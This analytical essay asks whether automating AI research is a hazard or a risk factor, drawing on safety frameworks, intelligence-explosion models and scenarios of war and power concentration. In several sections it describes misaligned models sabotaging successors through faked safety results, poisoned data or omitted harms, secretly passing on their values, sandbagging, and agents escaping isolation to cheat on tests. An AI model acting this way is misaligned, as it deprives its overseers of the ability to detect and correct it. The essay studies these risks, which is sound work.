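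A further objection is that AI research automation acts on many hazards at once, while governments usually prepare for them one at a time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, says that risk amplifiers affect every category of risk at once. It also describes how risks in one category can increase risks in another. For example, people who misuse AI can corrupt a model's training and leave it misaligned, and competition can push companies to deploy a model before they have fixed its faults.

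Suppose a government has one crisis team that can manage only one emergency at a time. The country faces three independent kinds of emergency, each with a 10% chance of happening in a given year, so the chance of two or more in the same year is 2.8%. If faster AI research doubles each of the three chances to 20%, the chance of two or more rises to 10.4%, so the team is almost four times as likely to be overwhelmed. A planner who looked at each emergency separately would miss this. The emergencies would probably not be independent in reality, since a single new model could contribute to several of them, which would make overlap even more likely.

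Defenders of the amplifier view can reply that the government should have a bigger crisis team. Some downstream protections cover many hazards, and Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend several, including emergency plans for extreme AI progress and the safe use of AI to help governments respond faster. Defenders can also point out that overload is still amplification, because the emergencies are what harm people in the example, and the objection includes no catastrophe that would happen without them.

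That reply is a good defence of the label but a less convincing reason to leave research alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that new laws, institutions and physical defences may take years to put in place, so a government that waits until the dangerous capabilities exist would start too late. A government that has not finished this work may need to slow the research to give itself time.

The choice between acting on the research and acting on individual hazards also depends on how difficult each would be. In the earlier invented example, reducing the multiplier on all three hazards from 1.5 to 1.4 lowered the total risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. To get the same benefit from pandemic defences alone, a government would have to cut the risk of a pandemic catastrophe from 3% to about 2.2%, a reduction of more than a quarter. It could also get that benefit by cutting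 the risk from loss of control, the largest of the three, by a tenth. Acting on the research is therefore more attractive when there are many hazards that are hard to defend against than when one hazard makes up most of the risk and there is a good way to reduce it.

Google DeepMind describes the ability to do AI research as a risk factor. It still recommends tighter security for models that can greatly accelerate AI research than for models that could help with a biological attack or a cyberattack.

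## The case that it is a hazard with its own route to catastrophe

The amplifier view depends on people being able to correct or switch off any AI system, however quickly companies develop new ones. Supporters of the hazard view think automating research could itself take this ability away, or cause a catastrophe in some other way even if people kept it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. People would never need to invent anything else, Good thought, as long as the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but the hazard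 view starts from Good's condition. If the first machine isn't docile, people have handed the design of every later machine to something they can't control.

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, proposed a rule to address this worry. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself, or creating new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. The statement lists this rule separately from its red lines on power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception.

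A separate red line doesn't prove a separate hazard. Speeding and drunk driving break different laws, but both are dangerous because they cause crashes. The statement names misuse and loss of control as the risks it is meant to prevent, so someone who saw self-improvement purely as an amplifier of those risks could have signed it.

The statement also doesn't explain how self-improvement would lead to catastrophe. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They describe two types of risk. The first is that rapid improvement could outpace governments and safety researchers and help dangerous capabilities spread, which is mostly the amplifier argument again. The second comes from automation itself, because people see less of the work when AI agents do it, and the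 agents might sabotage it. Risks of the second type would exist even if research got no faster, so Google DeepMind's finding that AI has not yet significantly accelerated its research as a whole is only partly reassuring.

### A misaligned model builds the next one

Developers might not notice that a model has picked up a goal they didn't intend, because training rewards a model for what it does, whatever its reasons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that a model might behave very differently once people start using it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing approaches to misalignment will be good enough as models become more capable.

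The company then puts this model to work on its successor. Clymer and colleagues write that it could generate training data that gives the new model dangerous knowledge or goals, fake the results of a safety experiment, or put bugs in the code to delay one. If its job is to grade the new model's behaviour, it could leave harmful behaviour out of its assessment. The new model would then be more capable than the old one but no better aligned, and it would help develop the next model. Eventually one of these models might be capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

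A model might not choose to build a successor. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself instead. Researchers now ask models about successors directly. In a test item from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model can make its successor follow the official specification, even if the model's own preferences are lost, or it can secretly give the successor its own values and make evaluators think all is well. The answer is weak evidence of what the model would do with access to a real training run, especially since the best models can often recognise a test.

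A misaligned model would face the same problem its developers failed to solve, which is how to give a new model the goals you want it to have. Even without solving it, the model could do a lot of damage by sabotaging the safety research, because its successor might then end up with goals that neither the company nor the old model had chosen.

The danger depends on whether anyone repairs inherited faults. To use invented numbers, suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious hidden fault if its predecessor was sound, and a faulty model always passes its fault on to its successor. After ten generations, the chance that the latest model is faulty is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company finds and removes half of the inherited faults in each generation, the chance levels off at about 9%.

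*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives evidence that automated researchers can reduce known alignment failures in other models. But the paper also warns that some failures have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Those failures are the most likely to survive into a more capable successor. An automated researcher that is mainly optimizing for its score might also tamper with the tests that do exist.

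### People lose track of the research

People could also lose control even if no model tried to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a popular plan for making very powerful AI safe, in which each model helps align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

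Much of this research consists of judgements that people are bad at checking. Researchers can't safely give a powerful new model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far it applies to that model.

AI agents doing research will sometimes make mistakes, as people do, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

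Even sound evidence can mislead people who combine it badly. Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if one AI model designed all five and gave them the same blind spot, they could all miss it one time in five. The company would see five passes in either case, and might be far too confident if it assumed the tests were independent.

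Researchers may also be losing the skills they need to catch such errors. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. AI help left them worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average didn't make them much faster. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before AI writes anything that experts couldn't understand. If that happens, a company could comply with the 2024 red line on paper by having a person approve every change, even if nobody understood the changes.

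In most sciences, mistakes like these would be a setback. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory proved them wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on being able to correct an error, because they might discover it only after deploying a misaligned model.

People also miss faults when they do all the research themselves, so only the extra errors count against automation. Automation could also prevent some errors by making it cheaper to run more safety tests. There are good reasons to expect extra errors, but it is hard to say how many.

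OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to cheat on the tests. The incident is some evidence that people can lose track of what AI agents are doing. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar cheating, so training can instill bad behavior without anyone noticing. But the agents were trying to pass tests and had no successor model to shape, so the incident doesn't show that a model would pass on its aims. OpenAI also stopped the agents, but that might not happen with more capable models.

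### One side gets too far ahead

An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could still contribute to a catastrophe if the owner misuses it. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A company or state that automated its AI research first might gain such an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the result a strategic monopoly.

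One objection is that no country has a big enough lead. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the US and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country with fully automated AI research could leap ahead anyway.

The model that Chan, Winter and colleagues use to estimate how fast AI progress might accelerate also shows how a lead could grow. In it, the quality of AI software (roughly, how much a developer can get out of the same chips) first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Suppose one country fully automates its research six months before its rival does. At that point, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as its rival's. Seventeen months later, it is roughly 40 times as good, though the rival is still six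 months behind on the same path.

This calculation assumes that progress keeps accelerating and that the rival has to make every advance for itself. The second assumption is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". If the rival can steal the leader's newest model, it doesn't have to spend six months catching up.

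The leader must also turn better software into power. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine that it could quickly develop new weapons and perhaps overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. New weapons also need factories and testing, which AI may speed up much less than research.

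Seizing power inside a country might need less hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that people with privileged or secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated much of its army and civil service would need fewer people to cooperate. A general planning a coup today has to worry that the soldiers will refuse, but would not have that problem if the soldiers were machines under the general's control.

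### A rival attacks first

The prospect of such a lead could start a war even if no country ever gained one. Suppose a government learns that a rival is about to automate its AI research completely. It can't be sure how fast the research will go, and it doesn't trust the rival's promise to use the results peacefully. Because it may soon be too late to act, the government attacks the rival's data centres, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and the rival retaliates. Millions of people could die before anyone had built a dangerous model, even if the research would never have produced one.

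Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage of this kind, and hope to turn the threats into a stable form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as an activity that states should deter, and distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. They think that clear warnings and gradual escalation would make war less likely. But they accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' research or stealing their best models.

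According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this sort of deterrence requires security strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that better security could stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage from working. Countries could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous. A company that protects its models well against thieves might therefore make war more likely.

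There are good reasons to doubt that a war would start this way. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The US and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

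Deterrence requires countries to see each other's research so they know when to make threats, but clear evidence that a rival's research is succeeding may persuade them to attack.

### Are these routes direct?

The table below applies the direct-effect test to each route. As in the earlier example, the list of hazards includes pandemic, war and loss of control.

| Route | What harms people | Direct effect? | Change to the list that reverses the result |
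|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model shapes its successors | Loss of control | No | Remove loss of control |
| People miss a fault in the research | Loss of control | No | Remove loss of control |
| One company or state gets too far ahead | Unchecked power | Yes | Add concentrated power |
| A rival attacks first | War | No | Remove war |

The hazard view does worse on this test than one might expect. Most of its detailed arguments concern loss of control, and they describe a direct effect only if loss of control isn't listed separately. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss automated research under loss of control, so their list groups the two. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk in itself, and it should be listed separately because it could also happen with models designed by hand. In that case, AI research automation makes loss of control more likely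 but isn't a separate hazard.

A supporter could answer that a misaligned predecessor can sabotage a new model only when AI does AI research, so perhaps the list should include only loss of control over models built entirely by people. Sabotage would then count as a direct effect. But the same move would work for any hazard. If an analyst listed only pandemics that began without AI's help, every AI-assisted pandemic would also count as a direct effect of AI research automation.

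The route through unchecked power is a better candidate. It requires no war, pandemic or disobedient AI, so it passes the test when the original list is used. But people have seized power for thousands of years without computers, which is a good reason to list concentrated power as a separate hazard. The strongest case for a direct effect is a lead that all other states together could never reverse, because it is hard to see how anyone could get that far ahead without automating research.

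A pre-emptive attack is harder to classify. Under the test, AI research automation has no direct effect here, because bombs and missiles kill people and war is already on the list. But the earlier example also had a rule against double counting, which assigned each catastrophe to the hazard that started it. Automated research starts this war, so under that rule the deaths might be attributed to AI research automation. An analyst can apply the rule that way only after deciding that AI research automation is a hazard, which is the point in dispute.

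Even if society were fully protected against pathogens, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI, faster AI research could still lead to harm. A company or government could use an obedient AI to seize unchecked power, and a frightened rival could launch a pre-emptive missile attack. However they are classified, these risks weaken the best argument for the amplifier view, which is that faster research would hurt nobody if those protections were in place. Its supporters would have to add the prevention of war and tyranny to their list, and governments have long worked on both with mixed success.

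### Stopping it while there is still time

Supporters of the hazard view can also accept the results of the test and argue that they don't matter much in practice. The impact kills people who fall off a cliff, but parks put the fence at the top because nobody can help them on the way down. If full automation is the last step at which people can still prevent a catastrophe, a government should treat it as the hazard, even if loss of control eventually causes the deaths.

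Several writers think AI research automation could be the last step before people lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. Clymer and colleagues call the arrival of AI agents with strong autonomous research abilities a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready. Rendall and colleagues argue that people couldn't control a superintelligence determined to thwart them, so they would have to stop such an AI before it became superintelligent.

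This reply is strongest for loss of control, because a misaligned model would have reasons to hide its misalignment until people could no longer fix it. It is weaker for a pre-emptive attack, since diplomats can keep talking after the research begins. It also depends on how quickly superintelligence follows full automation. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between the two, which they think is plenty of time for rivals to intervene. If they are right, full automation is an important warning but not the last chance to act.

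The reply also supports treating automation as a hazard in practice only when AI systems are about to take over so much of the work that people could no longer understand it or stop it. A chatbot that suggests an experiment doesn't take away anyone's last chance to prevent a catastrophe, and neither does an agent that debugs a training run while an engineer watches. Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't show how close AI systems are to taking over that much of the work.

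## The case that it is both, or that the label depends on its use

The same thing can be a hazard or a risk factor depending on which loss someone is worried about, though both views so far assume that AI research automation has to be one or the other. A fire chief calls a drought a risk factor because it makes fires more likely, while a farmer calls it a hazard because it kills crops even without a fire. They can agree completely about the weather and still describe it differently.

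A reply in *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* implies that the label can differ even between people who fear the same catastrophe. On this view, a factor is whatever lies outside the problem an analyst has chosen to work on. Someone working on biosecurity would treat war between great powers as a factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would treat bioterrorism as one. The writer accepts that biological risks are formally risk factors too, but finds it odd to call them that because people in the field already worry about them for their own sake.

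Misaligned AI can also be classed either way. Most lists include it as a hazard, but if it might kill people with an engineered pathogen, a biosecurity planner could reasonably treat it as another factor that makes pandemics more likely, like terrorism or careless laboratories.

Whether AI research automation counts as a hazard or a factor depends on what the person using the label can change. An official who funds vaccine plants has no say in how OpenAI runs its research, so that official treats automation as a factor to plan around. A regulator who supervises AI companies can act on the research but can't build vaccine plants, so the regulator treats the research as the hazard and weak pandemic defences as a factor that makes it worse.

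Neither of them changes the total probability of catastrophe by choosing a label. That probability is

total = (chance of full automation × chance of catastrophe with it) + (chance of no full automation × chance of catastrophe without it)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies fully automate AI research, and that doing so raises the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 12%. The total chance of catastrophe is then 10.4%. A treaty that cut the chance of full automation to 50% would lower the total to 10%. Better oversight of the automated research that cut the 12% to 11% would lower the total to 9.8%. If the two policies cost the same and a government could afford only one, it should choose the oversight, and it could work this out without deciding whether automation is a hazard in its own right or a factor that raises other risks.

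This is a good reason not to argue about the label for its own sake, but the label can still affect how someone estimates the 12%. An analyst who thinks of automation only as a factor that raises other risks might add up its effects on pandemics and cyberattacks and forget that a company could use an obedient AI to seize power.

### Organisations that already use both

Several organisations treat AI research automation as both a hazard and a risk factor. IFP's two pathways are an example, since automation could bring existing risks forward or reduce oversight and so create new ones. IFP says either pathway could lead to loss of control, concentrated power, or dangerous capabilities that arrive before the defences against them.

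None of the three risks is entirely new. IFP's examples of the abuse of concentrated power include the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands in the 17th century to get a monopoly on nutmeg. The best candidate for a new risk is a model with harmful tendencies that is fully in charge of developing its successors, but that is also a kind of loss of control.

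Amazon gives automated AI R&D its own threshold, alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks, as one would expect for a hazard. But a model crosses this threshold only if it could replace human researchers and fully automate work on frontier models "that will pose severe risk", for example by helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under a literal reading, a model that could do all AI research by itself wouldn't cross the threshold if the models it built were harmless.

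In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) applied this threshold to one of the company's models. They warned of research cycles in which each model improves the next with little human oversight, and called the dangers "systemic hazards". Their tests included ordinary engineering problems, such as repairing a damaged language model and making a training script run faster. METR checked Nova Premier's work on six of these tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was clearly worse than the reference. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out whole research projects aimed at developing weapons or hacking methods.

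The threshold's mention of weapons made no difference for Nova Premier, because the model can't do AI research for any purpose. If a later Amazon model can do such research, the company will have to decide whether the threshold covers research with no obvious link to weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes three risk domains that the Forum's members broadly agree on: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and "advanced autonomous behavior". The paper puts full automation of AI R&D in the third domain, whose risks it calls entirely novel. But the reason it gives is that rapid self-improvement could leave less time to deal with other risks and could outpace governance, which is the argument for treating automation as an amplifier of other risks.

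OpenAI has classified AI research automation differently in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement, the company's term for a model's ability to speed up AI research, including by improving itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has four categories of risk: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement is not a separate category there but appears as a possible cause of loss of control.

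The second document explains how OpenAI complies with Californian and European law, so its categories probably follow the ones that regulators use. On publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore gives automation its own category for its own decisions and puts it under loss of control when it reports to regulators. This is good evidence that in practice the label depends on its use, though it doesn't show that either use is wise.

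### Two tests for entry into a safety framework

OpenAI and the Forum have both published criteria for which risks belong in a safety framework. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Forum looks for four features: a credible pathway to extreme harm, severity and scale, heightened marginal risk (the model must add danger beyond what existing tools allow), and velocity and irreversibility. The two lists roughly match, except that the Forum doesn't require a risk to be measurable.

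The table below applies the criteria to AI research automation. "On its own" means through unchecked power, the only route to catastrophe described earlier that doesn't require a pandemic, war or loss of control.

| Criterion | On its own | Through other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible or credible | Yes, but speculative | Yes |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | No | Partly |
| Severe | Yes, if the winner abuses its power | Yes |
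| Net new, or heightened marginal risk | Yes, if the lead is bigger than anyone could get without AI | Yes, if attacks become cheaper or open to more people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, if nobody can catch up | Yes for loss of control, less clearly for most cyberattacks |

Plausibility is an easy standard to meet. OpenAI asks only for an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and the Forum accepts unlikely paths. Neither considers how many steps the path has. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that nobody can yet do a proper risk-modelling analysis of how automated AI R&D might cause harm, because it has no historical precedent. That makes it hard to estimate the probability of any path, but it is still possible to identify one. The same paper says that automated AI R&D "is not a misuse risk" but would make all misuse risks worse and loss of control more likely.

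The severity criterion is harder for AI research automation to meet unless other harms are counted. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily cause that much harm. Faster research does not cause it directly, and even a company with an unbeatable lead might use that lead only to sell better software.

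OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if the tools of about 2021 could not have produced it at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same attackers. A pathogen that a government laboratory could already make would be net new in the hands of a small group. A risk factor can therefore meet this criterion just by making an old harm, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack, cheaper to cause.

Acceleration is not irremediable in itself, because a company can stop its research, but it becomes so if it leads to something people can't undo, such as losing control of a model. The Forum adds that risks of this type usually lack adequate warning signs. With AI research automation, a company's staff get more warning than people outside, because they can watch figures like Anthropic's 26% rise for months.

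AI research automation meets the measurability criterion least well. OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Developers can test whether a model is good at AI research, but a high score is weak evidence of whether anyone will lose control of its successors or seize power with them. One researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion one is worried about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Other harms are easier to measure. For example, a developer can test each new model's knowledge of virology, but that measures how dangerous the model is, not how much automation contributed to the danger.

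OpenAI is more optimistic, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes all three of the company's tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* disagrees, partly because OpenAI hasn't defined the "generational improvement" that its threshold mentions. OpenAI's own reason for tracking self-improvement also fits the measurability criterion badly. The company calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but describes it as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

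OpenAI chose to track self-improvement alongside biology and cybersecurity in its framework, although the harm it describes is mostly that new risks would appear faster than the company could find and manage them. It could have put self-improvement in the framework's "research categories" instead. These include capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety test.

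Few people would deny that cyberattack is a hazard, but in the framework it evidently can be a risk factor as well. OpenAI worries about attacks on outside targets, but also that a model able to act on its own for long periods could hack past the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to manage "all other risks".

AI research automation meets most of the criteria more easily through other harms than on its own. The criteria don't require harm to be direct, so including research automation in a company's safety framework doesn't show that it is a hazard in its own right. The criteria may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still applying the existing version to a new model in September.

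### Counting the same deaths twice

One objection to using both labels is that it counts the same deaths twice. Suppose a country expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year from pandemics, 400 of which would not happen if nobody automated AI research. If the government's list of risks shows 1,000 deaths for pandemics and another 400 for AI research automation, the total appears to be 1,400.

One solution is to assign each death to a single line. The government could list 600 under pandemics and 400 under automation, or all 1,000 under pandemics. Either gives the right sum if everyone follows the same rule. The rule used earlier counts a catastrophe under the hazard that started it, but others are possible. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* imagines a pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that destroys civilisation. The earlier rule would count this under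 the pandemic, but the writer suggests that the war might be the real existential risk "because it happened last".

Any such rule can mislead people about what to do. If all 1,000 deaths are counted under pandemics, the total for AI research automation is zero, and a minister might conclude that slowing the research would save nobody.

To choose between policies, it is better to compare total deaths with and without each one. Stopping the automation would save 400 lives a year. A vaccine programme that halved pandemic deaths would save 500. Doing both would save 700, not 900, because the vaccines would then halve 600 deaths instead of 1,000. The government can calculate these figures without assigning any death to a cause. In reality the estimate of 400 would be very uncertain, but it would be equally uncertain if automation had only one label.

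### Leaving the work to someone else

A more practical worry is that if several agencies share responsibility for AI research automation, none of them will deal with it. A biosecurity agency might assume that the AI regulator is handling it, while the AI regulator assumes that pandemics are the biosecurity agency's job.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises xAI's safety framework for discussing only malicious use and loss of control, and for leaving out automated AI R&D without giving a reason. xAI did say it would monitor the share of its code that its own models write. The reviewers thought this showed some awareness of the risk but did not manage it systematically.

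But xAI gave automation no label rather than two, so its example shows only that a company can neglect the subject if no part of its framework clearly covers it. A single label could also lead to neglect. If a company classifies automation under loss of control, as OpenAI does for regulators, its loss-of-control team may never ask whether faster research will lead sooner to a model that helps design pathogens. If it classifies automation under biological and cyber risks, its staff may miss a model that sabotages its successor.

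The remedy is to assign responsibility explicitly. IFP, which uses both pathways, recommends that the White House set clear roles for government agencies on AI, and that one of them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write guidelines on managing the risks of rapid capability improvement. Other agencies would still have work to do, because an AI regulator is unlikely to have expertise in other fields, such as how long it takes to build a vaccine plant.

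## Whether faster AI research raises total risk, moves it earlier or lowers it

A risk factor raises the total probability of catastrophe. AI research automation would not be one if it only brought forward a catastrophe that was coming anyway, or if it prevented more catastrophes than it caused. In the second case, slowing it down would lead to more deaths. The effect on total risk depends largely on how much faster research could get, since a small speed-up would make little difference either way.

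### How fast research could get

Once AI systems can do all the research, better software lets a developer run more copies of a model on the same chips, and those copies then improve the software again. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

Economists describe the balance between these forces with a number, r, for the returns to research effort. If software becomes twice as good each time total research effort doubles, r is 1. If it becomes four times as good, r is 2. Under full automation, progress slows when r is below 1, because each improvement adds too few automated researchers to keep up the pace. Progress continues at the same rate when r is 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. The acceleration must eventually end, because r will fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

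Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges were wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1.

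Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4, to reach their figure of a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years of full automation. In their model, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up takes about 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine doublings, starting at 4.5 months and each 76% as long as the last:

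4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The answer is very sensitive to r. If r were 1.1 and ideas got harder to find at the same rate, the same model would take about five years and 33 doublings to reach a tenfold speed-up, which is a ten-billion-fold improvement in software (ten powers of ten). The research organisation Forethought estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten after full automation before it hit its limits. With a low r, the acceleration might therefore end before research was ten times as fast.

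Ho and Whitfill are wary of their own estimates. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from others. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Economists also designed the underlying model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested the model on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

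### What could hold research back

If the number of automated researchers rose sharply while the supply of chips stayed the same, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments. Under one standard assumption about how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute, Ho and Whitfill find that all their estimates of r fall by two-thirds, to below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a different formula, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a year of progress in about 12 days.

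Nobody knows which assumption is right. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited available data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can use small experiments to learn what will work in a large model, as they sometimes can already, compute matters less.

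Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers reduce the need for such text by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. The same method should work for much of AI research, where results are often quick to check.

Another obstacle is work that AI can't do. If people still had to do a few essential tasks, those tasks would limit how fast research could go overall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by separating two kinds of progress. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and it has to need less computing power to run, or the developer will have to spread the same chips across more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a version of r for each kind of progress, and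 research keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

The baseline estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and only 1.07 for getting cheaper. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both numbers were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to research, which could make one more likely.

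Training runs can also take a long time, no matter how many researchers there are. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that these delays could shrink as research speeds up, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI, and shows how much depends on whether that time can keep shrinking. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and AI can't improve without limit in that time, however much each generation achieves. Ord thinks there is very likely to be some minimum.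 He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while generation time fell, continue for a while at a fast but constant growth rate, and then level off.

Faster research could be dangerous even without an explosion in this mathematical sense. Ord points out that if research went ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year. The evidence can't show that this will happen, but a speed-up of that size is plausible enough that its effect on total risk matters.

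### Less time in danger, but a riskier change

Getting through a dangerous period quickly can be safer than staying in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from a change, such as the arrival of AI that far surpasses people, and depends mostly on how well people handle it. Faster AI research could shorten the time people are exposed to state risks, but it could also make the transition more dangerous.

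Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until advanced AI arrives and makes it safe. The arrival itself carries a 5% risk. The total is

total risk = 1 − (1 − yearly state risk)^years × (1 − transition risk)

The table compares a 20-year wait with a 5-year wait.

| Years until advanced AI | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 14.1% |
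| 5 | 5% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.2% |
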